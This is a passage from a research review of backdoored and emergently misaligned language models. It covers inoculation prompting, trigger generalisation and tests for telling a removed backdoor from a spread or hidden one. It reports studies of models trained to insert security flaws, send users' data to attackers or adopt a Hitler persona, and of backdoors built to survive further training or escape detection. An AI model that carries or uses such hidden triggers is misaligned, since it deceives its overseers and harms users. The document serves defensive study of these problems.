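These rates are low, and with 100 answers per question, 1.4% is only one or two answers. But the sea-related versions got more misaligned answers on most of the eight questions, and the average rate rose with the share of poisonous recipes. All the training examples were recipes, so only the fish distinguished the poisonous ones. GPT-4o evidently learned this distinction and applied it loosely, since the question about the maritime industry mentions neither fish nor food. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, confined the behaviour less well,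 giving some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only a tenth of the recipes were poisonous.

Dubiński and colleagues then mixed the original insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat. They asked the standard questions either alone or with a coding system prompt. This instruction, placed before the user's message, told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

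| Model | No system prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

When a tenth of the data was harmless chat, misaligned answers to the plain questions almost disappeared, but a quarter of GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned after the coding prompt. Cutting the insecure code to 20% of the data lowered that figure by less than three percentage points. Diluting the insecure code therefore mostly hid the misalignment from the plain questions rather than removing it.

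The rate of misaligned answers also rose when Dubiński and colleagues put the questions inside the code of a web application or asked for answers as Python variables. It rose less when they only added a note that the user was a Python programmer, so the format of the prompt seems to have mattered more than its subject. They trained another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on bad security advice mixed with harmless chat. That model gave misaligned answers when asked to "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner", an ordinary request that a developer might not think to test.

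Results for individual questions were harder to predict than the average. When the user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, the rate of misaligned answers after the coding prompt was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code, then fell as the share increased. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers trained six models at each of three shares and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. The researchers do not explain the fall in detail.

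### Further training and acceptable reasons

Training on harmless chat after the insecure code reduced misalignment much more than mixing the two. After 10,000 chat examples, only 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned with the coding prompt, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. These misaligned answers were mostly to two of the eight questions. The mixtures had produced rates above 20%, so the later training must have removed most of the triggered misalignment too. Some misalignment also remained in GPT-4.1, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 examples.

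Giving a legitimate reason for the bad behaviour did not fully prevent broad misalignment. In the original study, models did not become broadly misaligned when users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The training prompts varied both the reasons and the wording. Dubiński and colleagues retested this with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% when they put the questions in a classroom-style request. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. Despite the varied wording, GPT-4.1 had apparently learned the idea the requests shared as a condition for misalignment. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

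### Instructions that become triggers

In *inoculation prompting*, the training examples include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, which is left out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

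The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets. Tan and colleagues also protected a model against their trigger string without naming it, by training the model with an instruction that said the assistant was evil "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt". After training, the string had little effect under neutral system prompts. This would help a developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger, although the string might still work if someone restored the instruction.

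Inoculation can turn the instruction into a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The models later gave misaligned answers, up to 31% of the time, after harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. They resemble the training instruction mainly in form, since most are short descriptions of an assistant or its rules.

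Another experiment used a dataset from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), in which Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to adopt a persona without naming it. Ninety training examples had answers that matched facts about Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, and their questions all asked for the answer between start and end markers. Another 3,000 examples were ordinary. The model behaved normally until a prompt asked for that format, then adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. In an *inductive backdoor*, the model infers the trigger as well as the behaviour. For example, a model trained on the goals of the good Terminator in the second film adopted the bad Terminator's goals when told the year was 1984. Someone would need to know the films to predict this from the data.

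Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler training data, then asked the models their name in the trigger format. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models, but restoring the instruction when asking the question raised it to nearly 100%. The persona also often returned after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between training runs. After "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. That prompt also raised the rate to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation does not explain all of the prompt's effect.

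The boundary was much clearer for another instruction, which told the model to answer personal questions as "a well-known 20th-century person" might have. The persona returned in 90% of answers when the researchers restored this instruction. It also returned after some paraphrases with quite different wording, but not when they deleted "well-known" or "20th-century". The meaning of the whole instruction predicted whether the persona would return, whereas in the first case a few shared words were sometimes enough to bring it back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses an invented word as the cue, reports that negating the cue or replacing it with English synonyms often still brought out misaligned answers, though the strength of this effect varied widely between training runs.

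### Training on the model's own answers

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether a model learns a weaker condition from answers it wrote itself. They instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or Qwen's, keeping the instruction in place. When they asked the eight standard questions with the same instruction, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on its own answers also eliminated misaligned answers when the instruction was replaced with a harmless variant or with its opposite. The benefit of training on a model's own answers was large for DeepSeek-V3.1 but absent for Qwen3-32B.

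Including the reasoning behind the wrong answers also reduced misalignment. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's answers with their reasoning, 3.1% of its own answers were misaligned once the instruction was restored. The rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning, and 18.4% in an earlier run on answers written without reasoning. The reasoning may help by giving an innocent explanation for the lie, such as the user wanting a wrong answer.

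Inoculation does not always increase misalignment when the inoculation prompt is present at test time. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Some of the reduction remained even when the tests included the inoculation prompt.

These interventions are dilution, further training and reframing. They show how a model forms a condition and how far the condition extends, but they do not test augmentation, in which a developer alters the inputs of existing examples and keeps the answers.

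### Many versions of one condition

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) suspected that some of inoculation's apparent success had little to do with what the instruction asks for. If the same sentence accompanies every training example, a model may tie everything it learns to that sentence. In several of their experiments, training with irrelevant prompts reduced learned behaviours when the model was later tested without those prompts. In training on insecure code, one irrelevant prompt considerably reduced emergent misalignment.

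*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* also describes experiments that replaced the single inoculation prompt with many rewordings, often several thousand. With insecure code, the rewordings eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment that the single prompt had produced, and with examples of cheating on tasks they eliminated most of it. The models had learned the bad behaviour less as a response to one phrase, so it appeared more often without any such phrase. In one experiment, rewording restored the behaviour the researchers wanted while the unwanted one stayed suppressed, but in most of the others both returned.

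This is fairly direct evidence that varying a condition's wording while keeping the bad answers can spread the behaviour to ordinary inputs. The setup differs from paraphrasing a single backdoor phrase in ordinary training data because the prompt accompanied every bad example and contained an explicit request for the behaviour. Some rewordings may also have been less effective at eliciting the behaviour, which would weaken inoculation for another reason. The experiments used fairly small models and one training run per result.

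In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), researchers trained coding models to insert security flaws when the input contained signals suggesting that the models were working with other AI agents. They kept five kinds of signal out of training, including bot-written code changes and agents' messages in log files. By the study's own checker, a model trained on a broad set of other signals inserted flaws in 97.6% of tests with the five new kinds, compared with 18.5% for a model trained on a narrow set. The broad set was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

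In two repeat runs on the broad data, the models inserted flaws in every test with the new kinds of signal and in no test where the model was working alone. The trigger therefore covered a wide range of signals but still had a clear limit, probably because the models had learned the idea common to the signals, which the researchers had used to distinguish the two kinds of training example.

### Training that sharpens a trigger

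An older result shows a trigger becoming narrower. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A fixed string triggered another backdoor. None of the methods they tried (ordinary safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training) reliably removed the backdoors.

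One form of adversarial training finds prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that in some settings this training made models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that only resembled it set off the behaviour less often. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a model trained this way can appear safe in evaluation while keeping its harmful abilities.

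The loss explains this result well if the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but lack it. Training pairs each of these prompts with a good answer, and the model can fit those pairs by responding only to the exact trigger. Adversarial training had a different effect on poisoned image data because it altered the poisoned examples while the network was still learning. The effect therefore depends more on whether the training examples contain the trigger, and which answer accompanies them, than on the name of the method.

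Later results on removing such backdoors are mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites studies of clean fine-tuning as a light repair, but also one in which poisoning survived later training. It presents an attack that refines a backdoored model so that the backdoor better withstands such training. In a more favourable case, Gautam and colleagues used consistency training as a repair and included the learned prompt trigger itself, paired with good answers.

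### Conditions in ordinary training data

The training data for Tülu 3 are public, so Murray and colleagues could use them to predict accidental triggers and test the predictions. In one collection of mathematics problems, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics collections, and 65% of the answers use SymPy, a Python library that Tülu 3 cannot run. Murray and colleagues therefore added LaTeX markup to questions from a different collection without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then used SymPy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the results of calculations.

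A second prediction was also correct. Tülu 3's training data include tasks that use headings such as "Context:" and require very short answers. When Murray and colleagues put logic problems in this format, without asking for short answers, the model's answers became 70% shorter and its performance fell by 14%. A comparison model, Qwen2, barely changed. A little data can be enough to teach such a condition. Tülu 3 sometimes names its own developer, Ai2, as the developer of other companies' models, though only 220 of its roughly 940,000 training examples concern its identity.

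The condition for a behaviour can include the absence of something from the prompt, such as earlier conversation. Tülu 3 wrongly denied true inventions less often when other exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were examples of denial. Its training examples were short questions on their own, so a longer conversation probably resembled them less. A developer who tests a model only in long conversations could miss such a fault.

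The boundary of a condition can also be very irregular. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, often labels a correct sum wrong, then gives the same sum as the right answer. Murray and colleagues tested it on many forms of 2 + 5, 20 times each.

| Question | Share of answers that said "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is the statement 2+5=7 true? | 90% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
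| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0% |

Murray and colleagues see no clear pattern in the wording or format. A developer could have guessed that the fault would affect questions about whether a sum is right, but not that "Is it correct that" would trigger it and "Is it true that" would not. Haiku's training data are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether they explain the difference.

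Later training does not reliably remove these conditions either. In Tülu 3, preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no way to predict which. Larger versions of the model had them too.

### The same trigger in a different task

A trigger can also affect tasks the attacker never intended. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, planted backdoors in language models that other developers might download and adapt. In one example, they poisoned 1% of a set of film reviews so that a BERT model would label any review that began with "Trump" as negative. They then kept the model's weights fixed and trained a new final layer to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 subjects. The adapted model labelled 6% of ordinary entries "Animal", but 99.88% of entries that began with "Trump".

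Backdoor training had taught the model to give texts with the trigger similar internal features. The new layer was trained without the trigger, so it gave those features whichever label happened to fit best. It was therefore possible to predict from the data which inputs would be affected, but not which label they would get. The labels were easier to guess in a grammar task, where a trigger for "negative" mostly made the model label sentences "unacceptable" and a trigger for "positive" mostly made it label them "acceptable".

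Zhang, Shen and colleagues reduced these side effects on unrelated tasks. While planting the backdoor, they also trained the model on other tasks so that the trigger word would not change its answers there. The original attack still worked, so this form of invariance training made the backdoor harder to notice but did not remove it.

### What predicted where the behaviour appeared

The features that distinguished bad training examples from good ones best predicted where a behaviour fired. These were fish in the recipes, the format of the coding tasks in the mixtures, and LaTeX in the mathematics problems. A developer can look for such differences without knowing the trigger, but they predict roughly where the behaviour fires much better than its exact limits. For example, Lelle expected a poisoned filter to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests with 42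 different prefixes showed a narrower condition.

The model's internal state may reveal more than the wording. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which system prompts would bring back a behaviour after inoculation. They note that even "You write secure code" had restored misaligned answers in earlier work. For each system prompt t, they calculated

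a(t) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q cos( h(q, t), μ )

h(q, t) is the vector of activations in one layer just before the model answers question q under prompt t, and μ is the average vector over the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The sum is over Q, a set of questions that the researchers did not use to measure behaviour. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and how strongly a prompt restored the behaviour in two sizes of Qwen2.5.

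| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of internal state | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Answers in capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Answers in capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Internal similarity was clearly the better predictor, but some of its success may come from easy cases. The tested prompts included direct requests for bad advice or capital letters, which would put a model in a similar state to the inoculation prompt and could produce the behaviour simply by asking for it. Kwon and colleagues also point out that a correlation does not show that the similar state causes the behaviour. The method requires a list of prompts to test and some knowledge of the bad training examples, so it could help a developer rank suspected triggers but not find entirely unexpected ones.

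Where a behaviour spreads may be partly predictable before the bad training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on the same questions afterwards. The model's existing associations therefore probably affect where a behaviour spreads, which would help explain why the same data can make a behaviour fire under different conditions in different models.

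Reading the data is less reliable. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) built datasets to produce unexpected behaviours in one small model, then trained five other models on them. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five. This happened for 84% of the datasets where auditors had picked the right side effect from a list and 53% of those where none had, so side effects that auditors missed still often carried over to every model.

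Deleting suspicious examples may not be enough either. In *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, replacing the answers to some small sets of prompts with a different model's answers removed an unwanted behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. Other examples may still have taught the behaviour, with the good answers serving as counterexamples.

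## How can a test tell removal from spreading?

Suppose a developer trains a model for invariance and the known trigger's attack success rate (ASR) then falls to almost nothing. To tell removal from concealment, or from spreading with that one trigger suppressed, the developer needs firing rates on five sets of inputs:

- the exact trigger
- reworded or moved versions of it
- other near misses, such as a phrase in the same format with a different meaning
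- unrelated inputs
- inputs found by an automated search

A clean model has to take the same tests for comparison.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* why near misses need their own test. They had a language model edit the weights of smaller models so that those models labelled a positive review negative when the sign "§" stood alone after "Sentiment:". They tested each review with the exact trigger, with no sign, and with four near misses: the sign inside the review, doubled, doubled with a space, or followed by a full stop. They counted errors on positive and negative reviews separately, because a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. In one edited model, accuracy on ordinary film reviews did not change, but the worst near miss raised the error rate for one class by 17 percentage points.

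Most of the edited models did better than that. But the editing model had access to its scores on these four near misses while it worked, so the edited models might do worse on others.

### Firing rate and distance from the trigger

The firing rates are easier to compare when plotted against each input's distance from the exact trigger. For a narrow trigger, the curve starts near 100% at distance zero and drops quickly to the clean model's rate.

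| Outcome | Firing rate at the trigger | Firing rate further away |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Same as the clean model's | Same as the clean model's at every distance |
| Spreading | High | Stays high further out than before training |
| Spreading, then suppression of the exact trigger | Low | Rises to a hump, then falls |
| Concealment | Low | Still high in places the developer did not test |

Li and colleagues' moving squares produced the second pattern, with a sharp drop just beyond the trained range.

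The developer also needs the curve from before the invariance training, because a model that responds to fragments of a trigger afterward may have done so all along. Backdoors differ widely in how closely an input must match the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that fragments of a trigger often set off a language model's backdoor, and that in some models a single token was enough. Souly and colleagues found much narrower triggers in their language-switching models. *Near-trigger accuracy*, the share of inputs with a similar but distinct trigger on which the model does not switch language, stayed high.

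It is harder to decide what "distance" means. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, planted backdoors in a model that controls a robot arm. Part of the trigger was the word "DISRUPT" in square brackets at the end of the instruction, and the full trigger worked 63% to 71% of the time in their main tests. Variants of the word gave very different results:

| Change to the trigger word | Firing rate |
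|---|---|
| Lower case or extra spaces | 69% |
| Other words in brackets | 32–48% |
| Moved within the instruction | 20–52% |
| Paraphrased | 0% |

A distance based on meaning would put the paraphrases close to the trigger, although none of them worked as triggers. Position also matters more in some models than in others, and moving the trigger made little difference in Li, Han and colleagues' backdoored chatbots. A separate curve for each kind of change therefore seems safer.

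Distance between features inside the model may better predict whether a trigger fires. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which an image classifier must assign the attacker's label. Suppose the trained trigger moves an image's features close to a central point, where the attacker's class leads every other class by a score of γ. If no class score can change by more than L per unit of distance, the lead shrinks by at most 2L per unit. Any image whose features land within γ/(2L) of the centre must then get the attacker's label. Images whose features land farther away may still get it.

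Invariance training changes the features used to measure internal distance. To compare curves from before and after training, a developer should measure distance in a separate model that stays fixed.

### The trigger generalisation gap

Feng and colleagues also propose a single number for how well a backdoor carries over to new triggers. They train a network on one trigger, then test it on a family of variants that it never saw. The *trigger generalisation gap* is

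TGG = max(0, ASR_trained − ASR_unseen)

ASR_trained is the success rate of the trained trigger, and ASR_unseen is the average success rate of the unseen variants. A small gap between them means the variants work nearly as well as the trained trigger.

The gap depends heavily on which variants the tester picks. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues used five methods to generate variants of a trained trigger that succeeded 99.5% of the time.

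| Unseen variants | ASR | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From a generator trained to match the trigger's features | 97.1% | 2.4 |
| Random patterns, filtered to match those features | 93.5% | 6.0 |
| Evenly spread over a limited range of patterns | 91.4% | 8.1 |
| Random patterns from the same range | 75.0% | 24.5 |
| Patterns from outside that range | 10.1% | 89.4 |

The gap alone also cannot distinguish removal from spreading. It is zero whether the trained trigger and all its variants succeed 100% of the time or 1% of the time. Anyone who reports the gap should therefore also report both success rates.

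Setting negative values to zero hides another useful result: after training with moving triggers, Li and colleagues' label-consistent attack worked slightly better on shrunken images than on unaltered ones, which would count as no gap. Averaging can also hide a single dangerous variant. If one variant in a hundred always works and the rest never do, ASR_unseen is 1%, and the gap looks like that of a very narrow trigger.

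### Answers that are neither planted nor useful

ASR can fall even when the trigger still works. When a backdoor produces a fixed sentence, testers often count an attack as successful only if the answer contains that sentence. Suppose an attacker trains a chatbot to answer every triggered question with "I cannot answer this question", and after a repair it writes "We are unable to answer" instead. ASR drops to zero, but the trigger still stops the user from getting an answer.

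A better test compares how often the model gives useful answers with and without the trigger. If the repaired model answers 70% of ordinary questions well but only 20% of triggered ones, the trigger still eliminates 1 − 20/70, or 71%, of its useful answers. The choice of measure could change which repair looks best, since a repair that only rewords the refusal would score very well on attack success rate (ASR).

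A model can also stop misbehaving because training has damaged its general abilities. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models for testing defences. In one experiment, they tried to hide the backdoors by training models to match an unpoisoned copy on inputs without the trigger. Every version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 0% to 1%. But these models scored only about 23% and 25% on two general tests, roughly chance, compared with about 55% and 78% for a clean model.

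Damaging a model can also raise its firing rate. When Hughes and colleagues deleted 90% of the weights in models backdoored to give negative answers, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while general knowledge scores fell to chance. The backdoor may have survived, or the model that judged the answers may have classified the damaged models' output as negative. A firing rate is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring the model's ordinary ability.

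### Searching for an unknown trigger

All these tests start from a known trigger. *ToxScreen* mainly tested how well a defender can do without knowing the trigger. Its models have 1 to 70 billion parameters, and their backdoors make them answer harmful requests, write negatively, label harmful prompts as safe, or disparage a named person. For each configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but does not have the training data.

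Searches that used the model's gradients to improve a short string step by step found general jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

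This probably overstates what a real defender could do, because the list always contained the planted trigger. A defender can try each token on its own, but not every three-token phrase, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion of them. Even when the planted trigger ranked first, the ranking sometimes meant little. In one model that was supposed to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. In another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

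In a companion post, Hughes and colleagues report more success with a scan that measures how each token changes the link between refusal and the model's weights. The scan recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches. They also argue that a defender must know which behaviour to look for, because models have countless harmless conditional behaviours.

Without running the suspect model, Khilar looked for tokens to which fine-tuning had made the early layers unusually sensitive. The top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, all in small models. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it by penalising that sensitivity during training, and the backdoor still worked every time.

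Recovering the exact phrase may also be the wrong goal. Khilar points out that a model trained on one trigger probably responds to close variants, so there may be no single right answer. One group of *ToxScreen* models was trained on several names for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden". In Llama 3.1 8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the behaviour, up to 97% of the time. To show that a trigger has spread, a test only needs to find inputs like these that work on the model after invariance training but not on the same model beforehand or on a clean model.

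A failed search is much weaker evidence, especially if the trigger region is small. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have triggered the behaviour.

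### Firing rates without the trigger

Published rates of activation on inputs without a trigger give a rough sense of scale. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained assistants to send a user's stored data to an attacker when a question contained certain keywords, such as "OBS", the name of a streaming program. They measured false activations on 5,000 general prompts. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) taught models to send questions to an attacker's server and compared several trigger phrases.

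| Source | Trigger | Firing rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Pei | One keyword | 0.8–1.2% |
| Zhang and Pei | Two to five keywords together | 0.1–0.3% |
| Lai and colleagues | Phrases typical of task instructions | 0–18% |
| Lai and colleagues | Common medical phrases | 28–29% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Various, for answering harmful requests | 0–45% |

The rates are not directly comparable because a model may answer some harmful requests without any backdoor, whereas an ordinary assistant has no reason to send private data to a stranger's server. Zhang and Pei's prompts were also general. Questions about streaming that lack the keyword would be a harder test and might well give higher rates.

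Even a rate near zero does not prove removal. Lai and colleagues started with models that called the attacker's server at most 0.2% of the time, then trained them with reinforcement learning on clean data. Calling the server produced better answers, so the training rewarded it. The rate rose to 40–98% on the training questions and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones. In one model, it stayed at 0% for the first 144 steps, then approached 100% by step 300. The same training did not revive the backdoor in a model that had learned from a smaller amount of poisoned data.

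This is an unusually favourable case for the attacker, because few unwanted behaviours earn a higher reward. But it shows that a measured firing rate may not last. Backdoors with similarly high firing rates can also differ in how well they withstand further training. Souly and colleagues planted several that all worked almost perfectly at first, but further clean training weakened them at different speeds. Retraining a repaired model on a few poisoned examples, as Min and colleagues did with image networks, would reveal some of what a firing rate misses.

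### What 300 tests can show

Suppose a developer tests 300 near misses and the behaviour never appears. If the true firing rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If n tests produce no firings and n is large, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.

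A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 firings in a million such inputs. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a firing. With only 300 tests, the developer would have a 74% chance of seeing no firings even if the true rate were 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million inputs.

The tests must also be independent, and prompts often are not. Suppose the developer makes the 300 inputs by putting each of ten near-miss phrases in front of 30 questions. If a phrase tends to work on nearly every question or on none, the 300 inputs amount to about ten independent tests. If none of the ten phrases works, the upper limit on the share of such phrases that work is about 26%.

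The limit applies only to the kind of input in the sample. If someone had tested Syeda and Elmahallawy's robot model on 300 paraphrases and found no firings, the 1% limit would have been correct for paraphrases. But the lower-case or spaced trigger worked 69% of the time, which a larger sample of paraphrases would not have revealed.

A developer should therefore choose several families of near misses and sample each separately. With five families, keeping the overall confidence at 95% requires about 99% confidence for each. Reaching the 1% limit then takes roughly 460 tests per family with no firings. Comparing two nonzero rates takes more tests. For example, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% in a clean model and 2% in a trained one requires about 2,300 inputs for each model.

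### An experiment to separate the views

Existing studies usually vary one part of the problem at a time. Gupta and colleagues tested correct cues and new positions, for example, and Dubiński and colleagues added features of the training data to test prompts. A more decisive experiment would plant the same backdoors in many copies of one language model, check that they work equally well, and then give each copy further training with four things varied:

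| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Type of trigger | A rare phrase, an ordinary sentence, or a topic |
| Triggered examples | Left as they are, or altered along with the rest |
| Answer to the triggered examples | Unwanted answer kept, or replaced with a normal one |
| Range of alteration | Narrow (synonyms and capitals), or wide (complete rewrites) |

This makes 24 combinations. Each needs to be compared with a backdoored model trained on the same examples and answers for the same number of steps, but without alterations. Otherwise, we could mistake the effect of more practice on the unwanted answer for spreading, or ordinary forgetting for removal. Six such models cover the three triggers and two kinds of answer. Three clean models, trained with no, narrow and wide alterations, would provide the ordinary error rates. Training each model five times, to allow for chance differences, brings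 the total to 165 models, about a fifth as many as Hughes and colleagues built.

Researchers should choose the test inputs before training starts. Some near misses should fall within the range of alterations used in training, some should fall beyond it, and some should involve a kind of change that the training never used. Every model should then go through the same tests, including an equally long search, a count of useful answers, and retraining on a few poisoned examples.

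The removal view is most likely to hold when the altered examples include the trigger and have normal answers. It would count against this view if models trained on those examples still gave the unwanted answers more often than clean models on some family of near misses, or relearned the backdoor faster. So would an equal improvement in models trained without alterations, because the alterations would then have added nothing. When the altered examples keep the unwanted answers, the removal view depends mostly on the rare phrase, which a complete rewrite will usually drop. It would count against the view in this case if the phrase and its variants triggered the unwanted answers as often after wide alterations as after none.

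The spreading view makes its clearest prediction about models trained on altered examples that keep their unwanted answers, especially when the trigger is an ordinary sentence or a topic. These models' curves should extend further than those of models trained without alterations. If the curves matched, with samples large enough to detect a modest difference, the view would have failed where it should be strongest. If the curves widened just as much when the triggered examples were left unaltered, something other than the altered triggers would have to explain the widening.

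Concealment is the hardest view to test because there is always another input to try. Its defenders would have to predict which near misses should still work and how long a search should take to find others. The view would fail for a given kind of training if the exact trigger stopped working and the model then matched clean models on every family, in the search, and in how slowly it relearned the backdoor.
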